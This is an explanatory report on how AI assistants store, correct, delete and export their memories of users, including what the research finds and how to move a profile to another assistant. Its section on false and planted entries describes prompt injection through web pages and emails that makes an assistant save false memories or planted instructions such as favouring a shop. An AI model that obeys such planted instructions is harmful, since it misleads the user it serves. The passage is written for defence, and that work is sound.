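Later notes are harder to trace because many memory systems show the model its existing notes while it writes new ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which such a system wrote 967 notes from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted text can also survive in unused parts of a database, in index files and in backups. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, a software package that gives assistants a memory, copies the text of a deleted note into a history table. An assistant doesn't normally consult these leftovers when it answers, so they threaten the user's privacy more than the accuracy of its answers.

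*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on assistants with lasting memory, found that incomplete deletion is a weakness across the field. Many systems "forget" by ranking old notes lower, so the right question can still retrieve them. Tools that let users delete a note don't also delete the summaries and embeddings derived from it.

### Why a deleted belief returns

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested how often a model reveals deleted information when a copy survives. They put an invented secret into a small language model's memory, stored a summary of the conversation, deleted the original message and asked for the secret. The model revealed it in about two thirds of cases. An identical model whose memory had never held the secret never revealed it, which rules out guessing. The summaries repeated the messages word for word, so real summaries might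 reveal less.

A belief can also return when no copy of it survives. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote long conversations containing 456 secrets, along with other messages that supported each secret without stating it. In one example, a firm appears in a contract, the firm's owner in a separate filing, and the person married to that owner in records of a dinner. After the researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, a model given the remaining evidence could still work it out in 85% to 99% of cases. They had planted about eight pieces of evidence for each secret, which is probably more than a stray mistake would leave. But other messages support "User now eats gluten" too, including the request for a bakery and any wheat recipe the assistant offered because of the error.

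A system that regularly rewrites its summary has many opportunities to repeat the mistake. If each nightly rewrite has probability p of drawing the false conclusion again, the chance that it returns at least once in n nights is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error has a 5% chance of returning each night (p = 0.05), the chance that it returns within 30 nights is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. It is more likely than not to have returned by the fourteenth night. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI describes ChatGPT's background rewriting without stating how often it runs or how often it misreads a chat.

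The formula also assumes that the nights are independent. If the model read the old chat the same way every time, the error would return on the first night or never, and the chance of it returning during the month would stay at 5%. The real figure is probably between 5% and the formula's result, because each new chat about food changes the text the model summarizes.

A filter that stops nine out of ten of these mistakes reduces p to 0.005, which gives the error a 14% chance of returning within a month and an 84% chance within a year. To keep the monthly risk below 5%, the system could repeat the mistake on no more than about one night in 600. Correcting the source as well is safer, for example by attaching "this was for a friend" to the sponge-cake chat.

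### Choosing a correction

Deleting an entry is right when it is false or unwanted and the user has no replacement. The system should then also delete or rebuild whatever it derived from the entry. When Saleh and colleagues deleted or rebuilt every affected summary, the model no longer recovered any secrets, but they had complete records of which messages each summary drew on. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the model and keeps such records. When a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every message the model derived from it. This can remove useful information, such as a note about the friend's birthday if the sponge-cake chat had also produced one.

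Overwriting suits an entry that has a correct replacement. "User avoids gluten; the sponge cake was for a friend" is better than "User avoids gluten" alone, because it explains the old chat at the next rewrite.

Marking an entry as superseded, with a date, is right when the entry used to be true. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Chicago. The assistant should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi, but may still find it useful to know that the user once lived there. Marking the gluten error as superseded would be wrong, because "ate gluten until June" describes a period of eating gluten that never happened.

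The application should normally keep superseded entries out of the model's context window. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) tested two models by giving them four numbered statements and telling them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5, a small older model, and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3. Some of the outdated facts were true in the real world and the "current" ones invented, which may have made the models favour the old ones. Even so, relying on a model to choose between the two versions is risky.

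Adding the user's objection to an entry makes sense when the provider and the user disagree about a judgement that neither can prove, such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". The assistant should not use the entry until they settle the dispute, because the entry might influence its answers despite the objection.

If the system keeps the chat that a deleted fact came from, it must also be blocked from inferring that fact again. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that compares each proposed note with a protected fingerprint of the deleted fact, so the system doesn't have to store the fact in readable form. The filter catches only exact matches, so it would stop "User now eats gluten" but let through "User enjoys wheat bread". A broader rule, such as "do not infer the user's diet from requests made for other people", would catch more but works only if the model applies it. The user must also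 be able to lift the block, for instance after a doctor rules out coeliac disease.

The best way to correct the gluten error is to overwrite the note, label the old chat and block the inference. Users of today's assistants can overwrite the note and can approximate the block with a standing instruction.

### How well memory systems handle changed facts

LongMemEval (2024) was an early benchmark of whether assistants remember long conversations, and some of its questions concern facts that have changed. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham et al., 2026) found that 85% of LongMemEval's questions require information from at most two earlier sessions, and that no fact changes more than twice. The paper's own benchmark, Memora, simulates up to three months of conversations in which ten invented people add, change and withdraw information.

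Memora's score also penalizes answers that use outdated facts. If P is the share of required current facts that an answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the proportion of checks that concern outdated facts, then

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)).

Suppose a birthday cake recipe must reflect three current facts, such as the number of guests, and must not rely on one outdated belief, that the user eats gluten. A recipe that gets the three facts right but contains wheat has P = 1 and F = 0. With λ = 1/4, it scores 0.75, so a high average score could hide harmful errors like this one.

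Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory systems. Over three months of conversation, the best scores out of 100 were 41 for remembering facts, 53 for recommendations and 11 for reasoning that combined several facts. They examined 25 faulty recommendations from the best-performing memory system and attributed 16 to outdated information. The models they tested, such as GPT-5.2, now have successors that may do better.

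People often don't announce that something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. Its 400 scenarios test whether a model notices that the old fact no longer holds, rejects a question that assumes it does, and takes the change into account in an ordinary request. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time. CUPMEM, a prototype that marks each entry as active or stale when new information arrives, reached 68% using a model that scored 8.7% by itself.

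| Example of a question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the user still commute by cycling?" | 92% / 69% | 91% / 89% |
| "Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance?" | 30% / 14% | 78% / 75% |
| "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" | 71% / 55% | 32% / 43% |

In each pair, the first figure covers changes to the same fact, such as a new address, and the second covers changes that follow indirectly, as with the broken leg. Gemini usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but when a question assumed the fact was still true, it usually accepted the assumption. CUPMEM did much better on those questions but worse on ordinary requests, which make up most of what people ask an assistant.

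All 400 scenarios contain a real change, so they can't test whether a system infers a change that never happened, as in the gluten error. Tuning an assistant to score well on this benchmark might make it quicker to conclude that the user now eats gluten. *PACMI* (2026) describes a smaller benchmark that also checks for such errors. Each of its 100 cases mixes outdated memories with one that is still valid and one that only resembles the outdated information.

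Withdrawn facts are even harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues used a search to find twenty candidate messages, then let a model choose ten of them as further deletions. Ten deletions would have been enough to remove all the evidence for any secret, but in 39% to 76% of cases the secret could still be worked out from the remaining messages, often because the search had missed the relevant ones.

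These results come from research systems and models tested outside their consumer apps. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released a benchmark or method for testing the background processes that rewrite their stored memories about users. Outsiders therefore have to test the finished product.

### Testing a correction over time

The method is similar to the planted-facts test, except that the tester repeats it after the correction:

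1. Before correcting anything, ask for a birthday cake recipe ten times and count how many contain wheat.
2. Correct every copy within reach and note the date.
3. Once the provider's stated delay has passed, repeat the cake request. Also ask directly whether the user eats gluten, and ask a question that assumes it, such as which wheat bread to buy.
4. Repeat all three kinds of question after a day, a week and a month, and whenever the provider changes the memory system or the user switches memory back on.
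5. Check each time that "User avoids gluten" is still there, because a careless correction can remove the true note along with the false one.

The questions used to check a correction should not create new memories. A user who asks ChatGPT which wheat bread to buy might cause the error they are testing for. A temporary chat with existing memories switched on avoids this.

An auditor can improve the test with the paired design Saleh and colleagues used. The auditor gives two accounts the same chats, except that only one includes the request for a sponge-cake bakery, and then corrects the error in that account. If the assistant recommends wheat more often in that account than in the other, the correction has failed. Without the second account, the auditor could think the error had returned when the assistant just tends to recommend ordinary cake recipes.

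The number of nights matters more than the number of questions asked on any one night. Sixty questions in one evening test what the assistant believes that evening, but not whether the error will return at the next rewrite. If the error returned with a probability of 5% a night, a run of 59 nights without it would occur less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). One user would need two months to run that test. An auditor with 20 accounts could do it in three nights, if the chats differed enough between accounts for them to count as independent.

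A run of correct answers doesn't prove that the belief is gone. In one of the simpler systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, after the deletion, the assistant revealed 57% to 60% of secrets when it did its own search, but almost all of them when it received the surviving evidence directly. An auditor with access to the provider's systems should run both tests. Auditors should also keep the full replies. In some runs, Saleh and colleagues' scoring program counted a reply containing the secret as a failure because the model had put the secret in a field the program didn't read.

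### Amending a medical record

HIPAA's privacy rule gives patients a procedure for correcting their health records. The patient asks the hospital or doctor for an amendment, in writing and with a reason if the provider requires it. The provider has 60 days to act and can take another 30 if it explains the delay in writing. It may refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, if the patient has no right to see it, or if someone else created it and is still available to correct it.

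A provider that accepts a patient's request to amend a record must attach the amendment to the disputed entry or link the two, but it need not erase the original. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. A provider that refuses must give its reasons in writing. The patient can then file a statement of disagreement, and the provider may write a rebuttal. Whenever the provider discloses the disputed entry again, it must include these documents or an accurate summary of them.

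Patients report many errors when they read their medical records. In 2017, Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their doctors' visit notes. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% reported a mistake, and about 9% reported one they considered serious. The serious mistakes included wrong diagnoses, wrong medications and notes that belonged to another patient. Only 22% of the people invited took part, and the researchers did not verify the reported mistakes, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

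Trained professionals wrote those notes, and a fifth of readers still thought something in them was wrong. Nobody checks most of an assistant's notes before the assistant uses them, so the user is often the only person who can catch a mistake.

When companies correct information about someone, European law requires them to tell everyone they shared it with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The same duty should apply to assistants. If an assistant has sent "eats gluten" to a connected grocery app, correcting the assistant's note won't stop the app from ordering wheat flour. The provider needs a list of the tools that received the information, and each tool needs a way to accept a correction.

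If a provider refuses a user's request to correct an entry, it should also record the user's objection and its own reasons, and include both when it exports the entry. Otherwise, the next service will receive a disputed judgement as if it were a fact.

Keeping the original entry beside the amendment works less well for assistants than for medical records. Doctors may need to know that a colleague acted on a wrong diagnosis, and they can usually tell which entry is current. A language model may follow the old one, as Poikarayil and colleagues found. The provider can keep both versions for audits while giving the model only the corrected one. It should also act much faster than the 60 days HIPAA allows, because an assistant could repeat the mistake dozens of times in that period.

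### What users ask for

The interviews in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* include a mistake much like the sponge-cake one. One of the 12 participants researches topics for clients, and the assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own, even listing employers they had never worked for. This participant regularly asks the assistant what it knows about them, finds about 90% of it right and corrects the rest. Another participant mentioned caregivers once, and the assistant now ends every suggestion to drink water with a reminder to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. That participant has given up correcting it.

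One of the controls the interviewer suggested was choosing, message by message, what the assistant should remember. Four of the eight people who discussed it declined it. One explained that they could not define in advance when information would be relevant. This control would have helped with the sponge cake only if the user had foreseen that the assistant would misread a request made for a friend.

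Reactions to separate personas, each with its own memory, also varied. One participant already uses different assistants for business and personal matters, because untangling mixed-up information is harder than explaining something again. Another thought such controls would probably be overwhelming. Personas might have prevented the client mix-up, but few people would switch personas for something as minor as a question about a cake.

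The participant who works for clients wanted memories to expire. Each category would have its own time limit, so that the assistant would forget a project once it was finished, and there would be a general limit of one year. For the gluten error, the limit should depend on whether the user stated the fact or the assistant inferred it. An inferred change of diet could expire after a month unless the user confirms it, while a stated allergy stays until the user removes it. Expiry helps only if the system can't infer the change again from the old chat.

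The 12 participants were mostly experienced with technology and were reacting to the interviewer's ideas, but their answers suggest that many people won't maintain a detailed set of controls. Some may not correct errors at all. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial lasting several weeks in which reluctance to criticize a chatbot was one of the limits on correction. A provider could make correction easier by asking "Was the cake for you?" before it saves the note.

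### Flattering edits and weakened safeguards

Users who can edit their profile can also make it less accurate. Someone who has abandoned three exercise plans might replace "Tends to stop after two weeks" with "Highly disciplined" and receive a plan that is far too hard. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish between a user's immediate approval and their later judgement of whether the help did them good. They warn that optimizing for approval may not improve the later judgement.

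Preventing edits would do little to keep out a flattering claim, since the user can type the same claim into any chat. The user is also the person most harmed by an exercise plan that is too hard. It would be better to store the user's description and the observed behaviour as separate entries. The assistant could then mention the three plans the user abandoned and ask whether they still want the harder one. If the user deletes the record of those plans anyway, that is a reasonable choice for an adult to make about exercise.

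Edits that disable safeguards are a more serious problem. One interview participant, tired of repeated warnings about disability benefits, proposed a setting that would let self-described experts opt out of safety precautions. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* supports testing this idea for a condition the user names, but warns that a general opt-out would also suppress warnings the user needs. A person in crisis might delete a note about self-harm to get an answer the assistant would otherwise withhold.

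Providers can separate safeguards from personalization, so that editing a profile changes the assistant's advice on recipes or exercise without changing its safety rules. OpenAI, for example, continues to use context for safety when memory is off. However, users then can't control some of the information about them, and safety flags can also be wrong. If a novelist were flagged for researching poisons, the assistant could treat all their chemistry questions with suspicion.

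The provider should be able to refuse to correct such flags, but it should normally tell the user that the flag exists, record the objection and offer human review. A delay in telling the user would be justified in the rare cases where telling them at once could help them get around the safeguard. Providers can also avoid some disputes by storing less. Anthropic, for example, does not let Claude save criminal history or immigration status to memory, even when the user asks.

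## Moving a profile to another assistant safely

A user who has corrected the note about gluten may still want to switch assistants, perhaps because another one costs less or gives better recipes. Since March 2026, Anthropic and Google have offered tools for importing a user model from a competitor. The user still moves the text from one account to the other, and can easily move errors with it.

### What users can move today

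Anthropic launched Claude's import tool on March 2, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model. The tool supplies a prompt for the user to give the old assistant, and the user pastes the reply into Claude. Claude extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries, which the user can review in the memory panel. A user who wants to leave Claude can copy the entries from that panel.

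Google launched two import tools for Gemini later that month. One uses a prompt, as Claude's does. The other accepts a ZIP archive of chats downloaded from another assistant, up to 5 GB per file and five files a day. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the old chats appear in Gemini with an import icon, and the user can continue them. The tool imports only prompts and replies, and Machine Herald reports that it leaves out project files, attachments and AI-generated images.

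Google did not at first offer the tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. PPC Land reported that Google announced them for British users on April 29. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* describes the same expansion for Europe. The April announcement still excluded business accounts and users under 18. Meta also accepts chat files from other services, according to Tech and Social Cohesion.

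Exporting data from ChatGPT is easier than importing it. OpenAI may take up to seven days to prepare a user's archive, which contains the conversations and a viewer for searching them on the user's own computer. MemoryPlugin, which sells a memory tool, agrees with Zaman and Hoque that the archive omits saved memories. For people moving between two ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI suggests uploading the exported conversations to a new chat. ChatGPT can refer to them in that chat, but the upload does not transfer memories or custom instructions, so users have to move those by hand.

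In August 2026 OpenAI added a broader import to ChatGPT's desktop app. KOCPC reported that it works only with Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Cursor, which are tools for programming and office work. It carries over data including instruction files, Claude Code's project memories and the last 30 days of chats, according to GenAI Unplugged. Someone who used the ordinary Claude app for recipes can't import anything this way, but can paste a profile into ChatGPT and ask it to remember the entries.

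Direct transfers between providers would spare users this work. They remain rare, although European law requires them where technically feasible. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that promotes moving personal data between services, doubts in *A turning point for AI portability* that technical difficulty can explain the delay. In *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, Borem and Dusseault (2026) name three barriers: hard-to-use tools, incompatible systems, and a lack of trust between services. They attribute the small number of good options partly to this lack of trust.

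Companies do not always provide even a download of a user's data. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests made under American state privacy laws. These figures are not specific to AI assistants, and most assistants have a download button.

### Asking for a description or uploading the chats

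The old assistant can leave out or invent entries when it replies to an import prompt, just as it can when it answers other questions about its memory. The wording of the prompt probably affects how much it leaves out. Anthropic tells the old assistant to preserve the user's words, add dates where it has them, and "not summarize, group, or omit any entries". Google's prompt, which 9to5Google reproduces, tells it to "sum up what you know about me". A summary is quicker to check, but it may drop details before the new assistant receives anything.

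However the request is worded, the old assistant can summarize only the history and memory available to it. Mem, a company with its own assistant, warns of this limit in its import guide.

Details can be lost both when the old assistant writes out a profile and when the new one imports it. In the test by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT's answer to a general question contained 26 of the 67 details they found. If a new assistant kept 80% of those 26, about 21 would arrive, or less than a third of the 67. This example is pessimistic, because Anthropic's long prompt may well get more out of ChatGPT than the researchers' short question did. But in the title *Here's How To Switch From ChatGPT To Claude Without Losing Any Information*, Shanklin (2026) promises more than Anthropic, which warns that Claude may not always incorporate imported memories.

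If the user uploads raw chats instead of the old assistant's description, the new assistant draws its own conclusions from the user's words. This takes longer than using the description and loses different information.

| What may get lost | With a pasted description | With uploaded chats |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Any that the old assistant leaves out | Notes with no surviving chat, such as those typed into the settings |
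| Provenance | The source chat, and often the date | Little, if the new assistant keeps the dates and uses them |
| Corrections | Those the old assistant fails to apply when it writes the description | Those made on the memory page, because the chats stay as they were |
| Files and images | All | All, in Gemini's import |
| Habits the old assistant learned without writing them down | Most | Most, until the new assistant infers them again |

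### How the gluten error arrives

Suppose ChatGPT still holds both notes, "User avoids gluten" from March and the mistaken "User now eats gluten" from May. The user pastes Google's prompt into ChatGPT, which replies: "Enjoys cooking. Used to avoid gluten but now eats it." The user skims the reply and pastes it into Gemini.

The error has now lost its date and its connection to the sponge-cake chat, which is still in ChatGPT. It also carries more authority, because the user pasted the text and Gemini therefore receives ChatGPT's inference as a statement by the user. A system that gives more weight to direct statements than to inferences, as Kay's toolkit could, would then keep the error despite later evidence against it.

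Anthropic's prompt might preserve both notes with their dates. That is better, but an assistant relying on the dates would choose the wrong note, and the prompt has no instruction to label each note as stated by the user or inferred by the system. Users can add one, but if the old application never stored this distinction, the model will have to guess.

Uploading chats to a new assistant transfers the sponge-cake request but not the false note it led to. If the user corrected that note on ChatGPT's memory page, the correction isn't in the chats, so the new assistant may misread the request as the old one did.

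### A procedure for moving

The order of the steps matters because a mistake is easiest to correct while it is in only one account and its source is still available.

1. Inspect the old profile. Request the archive first, because it can take a week, and copy the memory page by hand in case the archive omits it. Then paste the import prompt into the old assistant and compare its reply with the page. In the example, the comparison reveals both notes about gluten.

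2. Correct the errors in the old account, and check that the corrections appear in the text to be transferred. The two notes become "User avoids gluten because it makes them ill; the sponge cake was for a friend."

3. Select what the new assistant needs. Someone who wants it only for programming can leave out every note about food. For choosing among chats, Attention Markets' *Liquifying Your AI Conversations* describes Liquify, a tool that searches them in the user's browser and exports the chosen ones as text. The sponge-cake chat should stay behind, because the user cannot edit it.

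4. Redact what remains. Passwords should go, along with other people's names and anything the user would not want the new provider to read. "A friend" serves as well as the friend's name in the note about the cake.

5. Transfer the text, after checking the new provider's training setting. It helps to write the origin into each entry, for example "I told my last assistant this in March 2026" or "My last assistant concluded this and I have not checked it." The next assistant can read such labels even if it has no separate field for them.

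6. Test the new assistant. Compare its memory page with the transferred text line by line, then ask for a birthday cake recipe several times in chats that create no new memories. Anthropic offers a button that asks Claude what it learned from the import, but the model generates that answer too, so the memory panel is the better check. If Claude has dropped the gluten note because it has nothing to do with work, the user can add it again.

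7. Delete the old profile once the new assistant has passed the tests, ideally after a few weeks of use. In ChatGPT, the option "Delete and turn off memory" leaves past chats in place, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. The user therefore has to delete the chats as well, and any files that hold the same information.

Moving a profile creates copies that are easy to forget. The reply to the import prompt leaves much of the profile in a single chat in the old account, and the archive stays in a downloads folder. Google also creates a new Gemini chat for the imported memory. Someone who later corrects an entry in Gemini should check that chat too, since it may still contain the original text.

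### Measuring what survives

Google and Anthropic give no figure in their import instructions for how much personalization survives a move. The simulation by Buhayh and colleagues did not include an assistant that reads a pasted profile.

A researcher could extend the planted-facts test to measure how much of a profile survives the move. They would plant the facts in the old assistant, move the profile, and ask the new assistant the test questions. Some answers will match the planted facts by luck, so the researcher would also ask an account with no profile the same questions for comparison.

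Comparing the new assistant only with the old one would be misleading. Data Transfer Initiative (2025) points out that differences between models may cause the same data to produce different inferences and behaviour. The researcher therefore needs a third account at the new provider, into which someone has typed the complete list of facts by hand. If E is the share of fitting answers from the empty account, I the share after the import and L the share from the account with the typed list, the proportion of personalization that survives is

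R = (I − E) / (L − E).

Suppose 20% of answers fit with no profile, 65% after the import and 80% with the typed list. Then R = (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75, so the import kept three quarters of the possible benefit. If the old assistant had scored 90%, the gap between 90% and 80% would mostly reflect differences between the two products, which a better export could not remove.

One invented person provides too few facts for a precise estimate. If 15 of 20 facts survive, the true rate could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%. With ten people and 200 facts, the same survival rate would narrow the range to between 69% and 80%, if the facts can be treated as independent. The researcher should test both methods, because a pasted description and an archive of chats are likely to lose different facts.

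The test should also include some errors that the researcher corrects before the move. An import tool could preserve nearly every true fact and still bring back a corrected error, such as "User now eats gluten", and R alone would not show it.

### Sensitive chats and other people's secrets

Several years of chats contain much that is irrelevant to the next assistant's answers, and few people would want to send a new provider everything they had ever typed. In *CTK*, Towell describes removing 263 of the 2,219 conversations (12%) in a personal ChatGPT archive because they held sensitive data. Towell was preparing to publish the archive, which calls for more caution than transferring it to one company.

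In October 2026, Tech and Social Cohesion described Selective Memory, a free program built by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group. The program reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude archive on the user's own device and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag chats that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which chats to keep and what to redact, and the program produces a clean file for the new service.

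Keyword rules are easy to inspect and send nothing to a company, but they miss what people express indirectly. For example, "The results came back and I can't face telling my sister" contains no medical term. The rules also flag harmless chats, such as one about the bank of a river.

The categories may not match the risks a particular user faces either. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that in a conflict zone, a person's ethnicity, religion or history of protest may be the most dangerous information in the archive. Because the code is open, local groups could add rules for these.

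The prototype also takes effort to use, because users must install Python, a programming language, and review conversations one at a time. At half a minute per conversation, reviewing an archive the size of Towell's would take more than 18 hours. CDT calls the program a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. The obvious next step is for providers to build selection and redaction into their own export and import pages.

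Removing a chat does not always hide the secret in it, because a new assistant given a large archive may infer the secret from the remaining messages. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested often did this. For a serious secret, moving a short list of chosen entries is safer than uploading hundreds of chats with a few removed.

A short list may still include other people's information. A user might reasonably tell the next assistant about their child's nut allergy so that it suggests safe recipes, but knowing about a friend's divorce will rarely improve its answers. A provider could at least highlight names and family relationships during an import and ask the user whether the new assistant needs them.

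### False and planted entries

A user model may also contain entries that someone else put there. Assistants read web pages, emails and documents for their users, and these can contain instructions written for the assistant. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could use such instructions to make ChatGPT save false memories. For example, a company might plant a preference for its own products, and the only sign the user would see is slightly odd recommendations.

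Moving a profile can hide the origin of such an entry. In the old account, its date and source chat might show that it appeared just after the assistant read a strange web page. In the new account, it arrives among dozens of genuine preferences in text the user has pasted, so both the user and the new assistant have less reason to doubt it.

Planted instructions are more dangerous than planted facts. Anthropic's import prompt asks for the user's instructions on how to respond, including those of the form "always do X", so a planted entry such as "Always recommend this shop first" would match. Before importing a profile, users should check most carefully the entries that name a product or website, or that tell the assistant to trust a source or hide something.

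Most people will not read every line of an imported profile closely, so the new provider should not rely on them to do so. It could label imported entries, treat them as unconfirmed and ask the user before following any instructions in them. It could also let users undo an entire import. Google already lets users remove uploaded chats one archive at a time.

### Who is asking for the data

Making a profile easy to move also makes it easier to steal. OpenAI limits this risk for its archive by sending a link that expires after 24 hours and works only while the user is signed in to the account that requested it. An import prompt works immediately, so a jealous partner with a minute at an unlocked laptop could paste one into ChatGPT and photograph the reply. Requiring a password before an assistant lists everything it remembers would help, although someone could get around this by asking about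 one subject at a time.

Before a provider transfers a profile directly to another, it must confirm that the user made the request and that the recipient is fit to hold the data. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) sets out principles for such transfers and calls for all parties to make reasonable, documented checks on privacy, security, openness towards users, and the identity of both the companies and the user.

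Checking every recipient separately would be a lot of work for providers and for small companies that want to receive data. The Data Transfer Initiative has therefore been testing a shared register. It vets companies before they receive direct transfers, checking whether they would store the data insecurely or misuse it, and whether the consent they ask for reflects what they will do. This vetting can't guarantee that a company will behave well after it joins.

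In American health care, hospitals on an exchange network largely rely on the purpose a requester gives, such as treating the patient, so a requester may be able to obtain records by lying. Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability* reports that in 2026 Epic, a large maker of hospital record software, sued a health information network in a case about companies accused of obtaining records under false pretences. It also reports that one company, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted in the case to sharing records improperly, though that does not prove the claims against anyone else.

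On a health network, one dishonest member can request the records of many people without their knowledge. An impostor would find this harder to do with assistants if every transfer required the user to sign in at the old provider. But a sign-in does not stop a company from lying about what it will do with the data, so providers would still need to record each transfer, notify the user, check recipients after they join and cut off those that break the rules.

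Software agents complicate this because they can request data on a user's behalf. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* warns that without a framework for trust, the risks of impersonation and unauthorized access grow substantially. Some people already give an agent such as OpenClaw their local files and their passwords for other services, which bypasses any vetting of recipients. It is safer to give the agent a prepared copy of the data. The Data Transfer Initiative describes a free program called context-use that converts downloaded archives into background information for an agent, so the agent doesn't need access to the original account.

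### The new provider's terms

Imported data falls under the new provider's rules. Google stores imported chats in the user's Gemini activity and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. So someone who had turned off training in ChatGPT could make the same conversations available for training by moving them to Gemini. Users can delete the activity later, but that would not undo any training already done.

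A comparison of five AI platforms, summarized by the Cross-Border Data Forum, found that most providers, like Google, train on consumer chats by default and let people read some of them. Providers should therefore show the training setting beside the upload button on import pages, and leave it off for imported material until the user turns it on. Imported chats may include years of conversations that the user began under a different company's promises.

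Terms can also change after a company fails. The privacy group EPIC's *Character.AI Chat Logs for 20M Users Enter Chapter 11 Sale* concerns chat logs that became part of a bankruptcy sale. A user choosing a small new assistant can't know who will own it in five years. They can limit what a later owner could acquire by keeping the corrected profile in their own file and giving each assistant only the entries it needs.

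## Agreeing on what an exported profile means

A user who keeps their profile in their own file can give it to any assistant, but the assistant still has to interpret it. Suppose two providers agree that every export will have a field named "diet". The first writes "gluten-free" there for anyone who asks for a gluten-free recipe, and the second writes it only for people who say gluten makes them ill. Each provider's assistant can open the other's file without an error, but the second provider's assistant may treat a passing preference as a medical need. The providers share a file layout but lack a *semantic standard*, an agreement on what the items in the file mean.

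### How health records carry meaning

Health software has separate standards for layout and meaning. FHIR, the format American rules require for patients' apps, divides a record into units called *resources*, such as Patient, Condition and Observation. Each type has its own fields. A Condition, for example, has fields for the diagnosis, the patient and the date the illness began.

FHIR's layout doesn't specify which words go in the diagnosis field. One hospital could write "coeliac disease" and another "gluten enteropathy", and software would treat them as different strings. Hospitals therefore use clinical vocabularies, which give each concept a code. SNOMED CT is the most comprehensive, with about 350,000 concepts arranged in hierarchies, while LOINC covers laboratory tests and other measurements, according to *Towards interoperability in infection control*. RxNorm covers medicines. Coeliac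 disease has the code 396331005 in SNOMED CT. LOINC has codes for the blood tests that help diagnose it, and RxNorm has codes for the iron tablets a doctor might prescribe for the anaemia it can cause.

*Making Science Computable Using Evidence-Based Medicine on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources* explains that a coded entry in FHIR names the vocabulary, the code and a readable label. Software matches entries by vocabulary and code, and the label is there for people to read. But FHIR also accepts an entry that contains only text, so a file can follow the format and still leave the receiving hospital to guess what an entry means.

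A third agreement covers what a record must contain. The United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI) is a federal list of items that certified software must be able to exchange, including allergies, medicines and test results. It also specifies the vocabulary for many items. *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations* calls capturing these items only a first step, because clinicians elsewhere must also be able to retrieve and read them.

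### Certified software that still disagreed

In 2014 John D'Amore and colleagues examined how well record software followed such agreements. Hospitals then exchanged patient summaries mainly in an older format, the Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture (C-CDA), which also combined a fixed layout with standard vocabularies. The researchers contacted 107 organizations and collected 91 sample documents from 21 products. Using automated tools and manual inspection, they found 615 errors and variations, which pointed to 11 areas where the documents were hard to exchange.

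Some fields held incorrect data, some entries had the wrong code or none, and different products arranged the same information differently. Other variations were allowed because the standard left certain details optional. The vendors had chosen to take part and supplied the samples themselves, so the count is weak evidence about the average hospital's records. But it shows that software could meet the federal requirements and still produce summaries that another product might misread.

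A 2018 follow-up examined test documents from 52 products and found progress but also remaining barriers. *Registry Forge*, a 2026 project that collects records with patients' permission, received a mixture of FHIR data, C-CDA documents and prose attachments in formats that varied by vendor. Its software had to decode the files, remove duplicates and match each one to a patient before anyone could review them. The project did not repeat the 2014 count, so it can't show how far the error rate has fallen.

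### Exporting everything in a documented format

A core list such as USCDI leaves out much of the data a hospital holds, so the 2020 federal rule on record software also required a full export. By the end of 2023, makers of certified software that stores patient records had to let a hospital export everything the product held electronically about one patient, or about all patients if the hospital was changing software. The export had to be machine-readable and its format publicly documented, but each maker could choose its own format.

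This freedom had a practical advantage. Agreeing on a common format for every item would have taken years, and the first version would probably have left out anything nobody had thought to define. With a documented format, an engineer at another company can at least write a converter.

The disadvantage of direct conversion is that n products with different formats need n(n − 1) converters to cover every pair in both directions. With a common format, each product needs one converter in and one out, or 2n in total. For 12 products, that is 132 converters with direct conversion and 24 with a common format. The Data Transfer Initiative uses a common format in its Data Transfer Project, open-source software for moving data between online services.

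*Approaches to Collect Comprehensive Electronic Patient Data Across Multiple Providers and Payers* found that patient portals generally did not offer the full export, which has limited its benefit to patients. Experts consulted for the paper expected portals to start offering it if patients asked.

For assistants, a regulator could combine both approaches. A small common core would cover entries where a misunderstanding could do harm, such as allergies, and a full export in the provider's own documented format would cover the rest. Providers could start offering the full export immediately, because they already know what their own fields mean.

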